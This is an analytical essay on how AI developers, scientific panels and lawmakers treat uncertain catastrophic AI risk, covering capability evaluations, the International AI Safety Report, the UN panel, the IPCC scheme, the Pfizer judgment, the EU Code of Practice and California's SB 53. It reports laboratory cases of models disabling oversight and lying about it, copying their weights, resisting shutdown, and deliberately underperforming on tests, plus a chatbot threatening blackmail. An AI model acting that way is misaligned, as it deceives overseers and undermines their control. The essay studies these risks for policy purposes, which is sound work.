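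Evidence that a model can't do something also becomes harder to collect. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but found no such limit. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. But this judgement relied largely on the model being roughly in line with past progress, and on a little extra information from Anthropic. METR was now extrapolating a limit instead of measuring one, and progress that year was faster than most extrapolations had predicted.

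The argument also depends on some assumptions about behaviour. A model that deliberately did badly in tests would look incapable, which is why the first of Anthropic's eight claims concerns concealed abilities. A model that really does fail today may succeed after a little more training or with better software around it, so it needs a new assessment after each substantial change.

### What an argument from understanding would need

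Once a model is able to cause a catastrophe, its developer needs some other reason to think it won't. One possible reason is an argument from understanding, which would show that the model has no tendency to cause such harm, even in untested situations. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or has just taught them to do well on the tests.

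An inspection method that could support the argument would need a known and very low rate of misses. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous hidden tendency. It applies a method that detects such tendencies 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and the method finds nothing. The remaining probability is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

To reduce the risk to 0.1%, the method could miss no more than about 0.9% of dangerous models. To be 95% confident of that, the developer would have to build about 330 models with hidden tendencies and catch every one. Even then, the result would apply to ordinary models only if the planted tendencies resembled those that ordinary training produces. Interpretability methods are far from this reliable, since monitors that work well on one model can fail completely on another.

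A theory of learning dynamics could instead show that a given training process can't produce the dangerous tendency. The theory would have to cover later training as well as the original run, and rule out the sudden changes with scale that Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case.

A developer might instead argue from control, saying that even a capable and misaligned model couldn't get past the monitoring. This argument requires much less understanding of the model, but it depends on reliable safeguards, and developers can misjudge those too. The commentary on the August report cites a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company then had to revise its earlier risk rating for the worse.

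### The case for precaution and its costs

Supporters of precautionary release rules argue that too little caution could cause greater losses than too much. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune couldn't say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. Anthropic adds that using safeguards early gives a company time to find their faults before it depends on them.

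Later experience gives the precaution some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biological tasks, and has blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons. He also says the biological safeguards have been commercially costly. These are a chief executive's statements about his own company, but they describe the kind of evidence that was missing in May 2025.

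Much of the burden of safety filters falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Biologists who design vaccines need some of the same knowledge as people who want to start an epidemic, and Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers may block legitimate questions. If one biology request in a million comes from a would-be attacker and a filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the rest, it will block about a thousand legitimate requests for every request an attacker sends. Most of the people blocked will lose only a few minutes, but some may give up on a useful line of work. As an example of the benefits at stake, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that in 2025 a biological AI model produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which revealed a promising path towards new treatments.

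The biosecurity forecasts allow a rough comparison. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the full set of safeguards lowers the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since the epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people, that is an average of at least

0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 lives a year

The true figure could be many times higher, because some epidemics would kill millions. But the safeguards would do more harm than good if they delayed medical research so much that the delay caused more deaths than the safeguards prevented. Few estimates of that harm exist, partly because nobody can count the discoveries that refused requests prevented. A filter that blocks only extended help with weapons probably prevents far more deaths than it causes. This is less clear for withholding a whole model that doctors and scientists would use.

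Another objection is that the rule may stop distinguishing between models. As tests become too easy for new models, developers can rule out less with each generation, until every leading model needs the precautions and "we cannot rule it out" is almost uninformative. Developers still have to decide how strong the safeguards should be, and for that they need some estimate of the size of the risk, which the rule had allowed them to do without.

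Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz relays the criticism that, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a threshold is badly drawn, as early ones often will be. But it also means that the promise to stop was weakest when the company could not give that assurance, which is the situation the promise was written for. Some laws now oblige developers to assess catastrophic risks, but doing so does not commit them to holding a model back.

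## Scientific assessments for governments: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Most governments lack the staff to judge AI companies' safety claims. Two groups of scientists now summarise the research for them. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, and a United Nations panel published a preliminary report that July. Both reports cover risks that nobody has yet observed, so they contain conjecture, meaning claims about future or unobserved effects that rest on argument or analogy. Ministers need to be able to distinguish these claims from findings.

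### Who writes the two reports

The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where world leaders called for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no specific policy recommendations. The contributors disagree among themselves. They include Sayash Kapoor, who is one of the writers, and the senior advisers Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, the latter of whom has warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity.

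The UN panel has a more formal mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must declare conflicts of interest. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and leave out military uses. Governments discuss what to do about the findings in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

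The UN General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote, but the United States later objected to the panel. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quotes an American statement that the US "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. The US also complained that the choice of members lacked transparency. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese.

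The two reports are less independent than they look, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other people contributed to both reports. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report as its source on several central points, including the difficulty of acting before enough evidence is available.

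### The evidence dilemma

Both reports use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting before the evidence is good and waiting until it may be too late. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, while governments that wait may leave society exposed. In its summary, the United Nations panel stresses the danger of delay, writing that once the evidence exists "it might be too late" to make the decisions that depend on it.

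A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that a suspected harm is real, H its size, and C the cost of a rule that would prevent it. Let f be the share of the harm that will already have happened, or become unavoidable, when conclusive evidence arrives. Acting now costs C whether or not the harm is real. Waiting costs nothing if it isn't real, and fH + C if it is. Waiting is therefore better when

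p(fH + C) < C

If p is 5% and the harm is 100 times the cost of the rule, waiting is better if f is below 19%. For fraud, f may well be that low, because a government can step in after the first cases. For a permanent loss of control over AI, f is 100%, and waiting is better only if p is below about 1%.

This calculation assumes that an early rule works. If it instead has only a one-in-four chance of working and, once in place, blocks a better one, then with the same figures for p and H, waiting is better unless more than 94% of the harm comes before the wait ends. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to act now, if one is more confident that early rules work.

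The speed of progress affects f. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws take years. Bengio also told reporters at the UN panel's launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, according to an automatic UN transcript. His own report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, describes AI agents as reliably completing some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but by May 2026 METR had measured 80% success on tasks that take a person three hours.

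### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is uneven. It is solid for harms from AI-generated media, for example, but for risks from future abilities it consists of "modelling exercises, laboratory studies under controlled conditions, and theoretical analysis".

The clearest case is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would require systems that can undermine human control, that tend to use this ability, and that people have put in a position to do so. Separating these conditions lets readers see how much evidence there is for each.

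Most of the evidence about abilities comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied files presented to it as its own weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In most experiments of this kind, they failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. A real loss of control would require several such abilities to work together over a long period.

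The evidence about tendencies relies more on analogy. Researchers trained an AI agent in a game where a coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, so it had not learned the goal they intended. An early version of a leading chatbot threatened to blackmail a user. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything more harmful.

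The International AI Safety Report defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Researchers can observe such behaviour without knowing whether a model has intentions. According to the report, some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report also lists what is missing, including detailed accounts of how a loss of control would happen, agreed danger thresholds, and evidence on whether today's laboratory results would carry over to more capable systems.

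This is mostly a good way to present conjecture, but it has two weaknesses. "Some experts" and "others" could mean almost any split, and surveys could have provided at least rough numbers. Bengio and colleagues also state without qualification that current systems lack the abilities to cause a loss of control. They base this partly on agents' failures at long tasks, the kind of evidence that has gone out of date fastest. In October 2026, METR still thought that limited abilities kept the risk from Anthropic's July models low, but by then its estimate of those limits was partly extrapolated.

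### How the reports treat unexplained internals

Bengio and colleagues list ten challenges that make AI hard to govern. Only one is that researchers cannot reliably explain a model's outputs. Two more are other gaps in scientific understanding, and the remaining seven include companies' secrecy about their data, competition between developers, unclear legal liability and the slow pace of lawmaking. Bengio and colleagues note that even if scientists closed the gaps in understanding, policymakers would still lack information that developers hold.

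Bengio and colleagues connect this challenge to several others. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet numerical reliability standards. Computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, which makes it harder to set testing standards, design oversight and assign liability. Interpretability methods offer limited help so far because they need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

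The UN panel discusses interpretability more briefly and more hopefully. It describes two ways to look for hidden dangerous behaviour. One is to read the reasoning steps a model writes before it answers, which helps only if those steps reflect how the model reached its answer. The other is to train a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators would need much deeper access to companies' models to use such a classifier.

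The panel also lists "mature interpretability tools" among medium-term developments, with no date, probability or supporting evidence. The research on emergent misalignment gives little reason to count on such tools. A government that counted on them might postpone other safeguards while waiting for an inspection method that never arrives.

### What the UN panel claims about AI agents

The UN panel's most prominent claim is that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and it adds that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. Scientific American reports further evidence from a cybersecurity exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which agents using newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions on the open internet.

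The claim is true but gives little idea of the danger, because it holds whether an agent disobeys once in a billion tasks or half the time. Documented violations prove that the rate is above zero. An office might accept an email-sorting agent that disobeys once in 10,000 tasks, but a power company could not accept that rate in an agent that controls the grid.

The publicity focused on a much broader claim. In the press release, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story, presented this as the panel's warning. UN News (2026) reports that Guterres introduced the findings by telling governments "do not wait", advice the panel itself is not allowed to give. The panel's report does warn that catastrophic outcomes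 are possible, but concluding that a disobedient agent could cause one requires further assumptions about what the agent can do and what people let it control.

The panel is least careful about the long term. It describes the field as advancing towards networks of agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems", and lists self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" as possible "long-term" trajectories. It does not say when the long term begins, how likely any of this is or how confident its members are. At the launch, Bengio called self-improvement "just one plausible scenario" and said that companies' progress might stall the following month. The International AI Safety Report also allows for progress that slows, continues or accelerates, and illustrates this with the OECD's scenarios.

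The panel handles other subjects better. It gives seven examples of areas where it cannot draw confident conclusions, including whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy and how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. Loss of control is not one of the seven, although the panel warns elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. This omission could make readers think the science on loss of control is more settled.

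Haste may explain some of this, since Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. The economics chapter also contains a serious mistake. Its main text gives roughly 1.2% a year as economists' median forecast of AI's contribution to American productivity growth, but a footnote gives the same figure as the forecast for total productivity growth.

### How the climate panel expresses uncertainty

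Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, have to label their uncertainty in a standard way. Guidance that Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote for them in 2010 uses four kinds of rating:

- evidence, which is limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency;
- agreement, which is low, medium or high;
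- confidence, on five levels from very low to very high, which combines evidence and agreement;
- likelihood, which expresses a probability where the authors can estimate one.

Each likelihood term has a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
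| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is different from probability. For example, anyone can have very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to land on six. With Knight's urn, the person who had counted the balls and the person who hadn't would both say that drawing red is about as likely as not, but only the one who had counted could say so with high confidence.

### Rating an AI claim

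The UN panel writes that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down, and that similar behaviour may make oversight harder. An author applying the IPCC's scheme would first have to separate the laboratory observations from the possible effect on oversight. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown despite instructions | Robust | High | High confidence |
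| Agents in ordinary use will do this often enough to cause serious harm | Limited | Low | Low confidence |
| AI systems will permanently escape human control by 2050 | Limited | Low | No confidence level or likelihood |

The laboratory claim would get a lower rating if it included a motive. "To avoid being shut down" suggests that the model was protecting itself, but it may only have been trying to finish its task. Better knowledge of model internals could help settle which motive it had, and therefore whether the behaviour is likely to appear in ordinary use.

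The claim about 2050 gets no confidence level because the guidance tells authors not to assign one when they don't understand the processes involved well. Instead, they should report the evidence and agreement and explain what the outcome depends on. The scheme therefore already has a rule for fields without an accepted causal model. Under that rule, the UN panel could still have mentioned self-improving agents, but it would have had to add "limited evidence, low agreement" and give its reasons.

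Another useful rule lets authors rate their confidence in an effect separately from their confidence in its cause. An AI panel might be highly confident that present oversight would fail if agents could work unsupervised for months, but much less confident about when agents will be able to do that. Governments could then prepare for the effect without first agreeing on the timing.

Other parts of the scheme suit AI less well. Climate scientists have physics, long records and climate models that they test against past climates, so their agreement reflects several kinds of evidence. AI experts may agree because they have all seen the same few charts. Ratings would also go out of date quickly, so each would need a date and the names of the AI models it covers.

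A rating of "low confidence" is also easy to misread. An author who has low confidence that agents will cause serious harm by resisting shutdown may have equally low confidence that they won't. A reader who sees only one of these statements could be wrongly reassured or alarmed.

The likelihood scale is also too coarse for severe risks. The IPCC allows authors to base likelihoods on expert elicitation, so an AI panel could in principle use estimates from the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The sceptics in that study gave a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group gave 20%. Both count as "unlikely", though the second is more than 160 times the first. For risks like this, a panel would do better to publish the full range of estimates alongside its ratings of evidence and agreement.

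### Too much speculation or too much caution

A reader who thinks these assessments give speculation too much weight could point to the International AI Safety Report's contents page. Loss of control gets about eight pages, more than any other risk, while AI-generated content and criminal activity, whose harms are well documented, get about five. The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous one had covered. Bengio and colleagues reply that they chose to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, where understanding is weakest, and that the UN panel covers the broader harms. That division is reasonable, but a minister who reads only one of the reports will get a skewed picture. Bengio and colleagues avoid giving a probability for loss of control, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such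 figures.

Ressa suggested that the UN panel's findings err towards caution, calling them "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty people from very different backgrounds had to agree on them, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. Requiring agreement could hide severe risks. If 30 members took a danger seriously and ten did not, the panel might leave it out, and governments would not learn that 30 members were concerned. Reporting the disagreement, as the International AI Safety Report does, avoids this problem. The search for consensus also did not always produce cautious wording, as the passages on self-improving systems show.

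At the launch, a reporter for the news agency AFP questioned the ban on recommendations. She said the IPCC had spent years explaining the science "and it didn't work". Bengio answered that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and mentioned the political disputes over the IPCC's summaries. He added that scientists are still free to argue for policies when they speak outside the panel, as he and Ressa do.

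He argues well for keeping the two apart, but the panel doesn't always do so. It writes that agentic AI "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. These are in effect recommendations. Evidence of harm alone cannot justify them, because whether to adopt incentives also depends on what they would cost and how well they would work.

The panel can still study those questions under its mandate. It is a factual matter how much a rule would reduce a harm and at what cost, and the IPCC assesses the costs and effects of ways to cut emissions without telling governments which to choose. The obstacle for AI is a lack of data. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from codes of ethics to binding laws, and found that people rarely measure whether the instruments work.

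## Law on harms that have not happened: the European Union and California

The UN panel can call a danger uncertain and leave the response to governments, but legislators and judges have to decide whether an uncertain danger justifies a legal duty. The European Union and California both have laws on AI catastrophes that have not happened. The EU's courts had worked out how much evidence precautionary measures need long before the question arose for AI.

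### The precautionary principle and the Pfizer judgment

The precautionary principle allows a government to act against a serious danger before science has confirmed it. It has no single agreed definition, but the best-known wording comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. As Janssen and van Asselt quote it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Under the European Commission's later guidelines for the EU (2000), precautionary measures should be proportionate, take account of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and remain open to review as the science develops. They may also make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

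The leading case concerns animal feed, to which farmers had for years added small doses of antibiotics to make animals grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws, banned four of these antibiotics, although nobody had proved the link to human health. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. It accused the ministers of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons.

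*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes mixed evidence. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin but admitted that it posed no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use related drugs. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk. It thought a full assessment would need figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of such transfer, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

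In September 2002 the court upheld the ban. It ruled that governments can act without conclusive proof that a risk is real and without waiting for the harm, but not on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, covering the probability and seriousness of the harm. Politically accountable authorities then decide how much risk is acceptable, since scientists have no mandate to decide that for the public. The authorities may reject their own committee's advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. Judges look for manifest errors and do not choose between rival scientific views.

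Because resistance is "virtually irreversible", the court also allowed ministers to protect drugs that doctors hardly used yet. In a companion case, described in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), it upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc. The committee had not assessed that product before the ban, but the court held that enough was known about other antibiotics of the same class.

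Forrester and Hanekamp (2006), in *Precaution, Science and Jurisprudence*, argue that under this approach officials acknowledge the science but base the final assessment on policy. Forrester had been Pfizer's lawyer in the case, but the objection still has some force, because a court that looks only for manifest errors gives officials wide discretion when the evidence is more than conjecture but less than proof.

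### How the Pfizer test might apply to AI

The court used "mere conjecture" to mean claims without adequate support in the scientific data available at the time. Many claims about AI rest on argument or analogy, but that alone would not make them conjecture in this sense. Evidence that models can match virologists at troubleshooting would probably justify some precaution against biological misuse, while undated predictions of self-improving networks of agents probably would not.

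Loss of control is a harder case. The laboratory tests in which models interfered with their own shutdown resemble the study on live rats, since both show that something can happen under artificial conditions. But biologists knew in outline how bacteria pass resistance to one another, so they had reason to expect the same thing to happen on farms and in hospitals. Researchers have no comparable account of why a model resists shutdown. Not knowing how models work inside therefore weakens the legal case for precaution, though the case might still succeed, because the court did not insist on the figures the scientific committee had wanted.

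Generalizing from one product to its whole class is also riskier with AI. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned but left GPT-4o mini mostly unaffected. If a regulator wanted to restrict a new model because of tests on similar ones, the similarity would therefore be weaker evidence than similarity between antibiotics.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it must be able to spread on a large scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

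"Reasonably foreseeable" is a test much like the one in the Pfizer judgment. It covers harms that have not happened but excludes those that nobody has good reason to expect. Neither test sets a minimum probability. A lawyer could argue that an existential catastrophe is foreseeable on either group's median forecast from the adversarial collaboration, or that the sceptics' median of 0.12% is too low to make it foreseeable.

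The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the rules for such models assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better one.

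### Estimating and forecasting risk under the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). (Bengio was one of the drafting chairs here too.) The Code's safety chapter invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. It concludes that companies should take into account where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they look for risks. A company that signs must take these steps before it releases a model:

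1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Write scenarios for each risk and model the pathways by which it could come about.
3. Test the model, including open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
5. Compare the results with risk tiers that the company has defined in advance, and add a safety margin.
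6. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards and start again, or hold the model back.

Open-ended testing is the only one of these steps meant to find surprises like emergent misalignment, which no list of known risks would have included.

The estimates in the fourth step can be vague. A company may give a probability distribution, a range, or a single word such as "moderate". Even a range can leave the expected loss very uncertain. If a company puts the chance of a major cyberattack at 0.1% to 1% and the damage at €10 billion to €100 billion, the expected loss is anywhere from €10 million to €1 billion.

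The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities, that users find ways round the safeguards, and that the model improves after release. Companies must also consider how accurate similar past assessments were. Suppose a company's next tier starts at a score of 50% on a test of laboratory skills, and its earlier models gained up to 15 percentage points after release from better prompts and tools. A 15-point margin would put any model that scores 35% or more in the higher tier.

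The most unusual duty is to estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework with a section for these estimates.

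The date matters because safeguards take time to build. Suppose the next tier begins at an 80% time horizon of 40 hours and the company's best model is at 8 hours. The company is then

log₂(40 / 8) ≈ 2.3 doublings

away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach the tier in about 8 months, and if it doubles every seven months, in about 16. If the new security measures take a year to build, the company is already four months late on the first forecast and has four months to spare on the second.

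CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that it could shape expectations worldwide. But the chapter has a weakness, which is that each company defines its own risk tiers and acceptable level of risk, and justifies them to the Commission's AI Office. In Pfizer, the court left the acceptable level of risk to politically accountable authorities.

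No one is required to score the forecasts, either. Companies send their full frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may never learn what dates a company gave. The AI Office could keep its own record of the forecasts and compare it with events, but the chairs doubted that it had enough staff. They wrote in July 2025 that no one there was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI, and they recommended a foresight unit.

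### What the Commission can enforce

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP.

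Signing the Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not listed, but they must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that, for companies that have signed, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

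A company can therefore break these rules without harming anyone, for instance by releasing a model without assessing the risk of loss of control. The Commission can prove such a breach from the company's documents alone. Recalling a model because of what it might do would be much harder to defend in court, where judges would probably apply the Pfizer test.

The duty to produce documents also helps with that harder case. In a later ruling on pesticides, the EU's highest court held that lawmakers must ensure authorities get enough information to assess the risks. The case note *Fact or Fiction* criticizes the court for hardly checking whether the pesticide rules met this standard. The standard would be hard to meet for AI, because a few companies hold most of the evidence.

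### California's veto, expert report and law

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties from AI-assisted weapons. The state legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued in his veto message that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in risky settings.

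*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Newsom's statement that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In the same message, however, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted rules informed by an analysis of where AI's abilities were heading. The paper also cites a letter to Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

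Newsom then commissioned a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, accepts modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence alongside harm that has already occurred. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. The example shows that some harms can be predicted before they happen, but it makes AI harms look easier to predict than they are. Physicists could predict the explosion because they understood the chain reaction, and nobody has an equivalent theory for what a new AI model will do.

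In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
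- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

No AI model is known to have caused a disaster of this kind by escaping control, so the harm the legislature wrote into the statute is conjectural. The statute's requirements are fairly modest compared with the EU's.

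| | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with the most advanced abilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report to the AI Office | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | Required under the Code | Not required |
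| Power to keep a model off the market | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

(The duty to publish a framework, and the fines, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.)

California's threshold was a forecast about which models would be dangerous, and it is already out of date. According to Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs, some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fall below it. If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, those models do not meet California's definition of a frontier model. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to the law he signed. The EU has less of this problem because its threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can designate models below it on other grounds. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes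 to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

State law matters more because the federal government is reluctant to regulate. In November 2026, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

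Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt measures that are hard to undo. They want studies of marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines, and they want policy to help produce the evidence. Bommasani and others have since proposed that governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, track harms afterwards, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith from bans and lawsuits. They favour agreeing in advance what to do if certain evidence appears, so that people who disagree about when it will appear can still agree on a response.

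Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable. They worry about who produces it and who gains from waiting. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had caused it. Much AI research also depends on money from companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 article had ties to businesses that it did not disclose. (Members of the group have listed such ties in later work.)

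A good record can also mislead people about safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch, in 1986. Even if 28% of flights failed, there would be about a 5% chance of nine safe flights in a row, so the record was not strong evidence of safety.

The most pointed argument in *Pitfalls* is that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues print statements from those debates next to similar recent ones about AI. The similarity is a good reason to be suspicious of companies that call for more evidence while withholding their own, but it is a weaker argument about the risks themselves. People who raised false alarms in the past probably sounded alike too. The evidence also differs. By 1965, when a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive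 evidence", large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and there is no comparable body of data on AI catastrophes.

Estimates of marginal risk depend on the baseline. If each new model adds 10% to the previous model's risk, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6. Comparing each model with the world before language models would avoid this problem.

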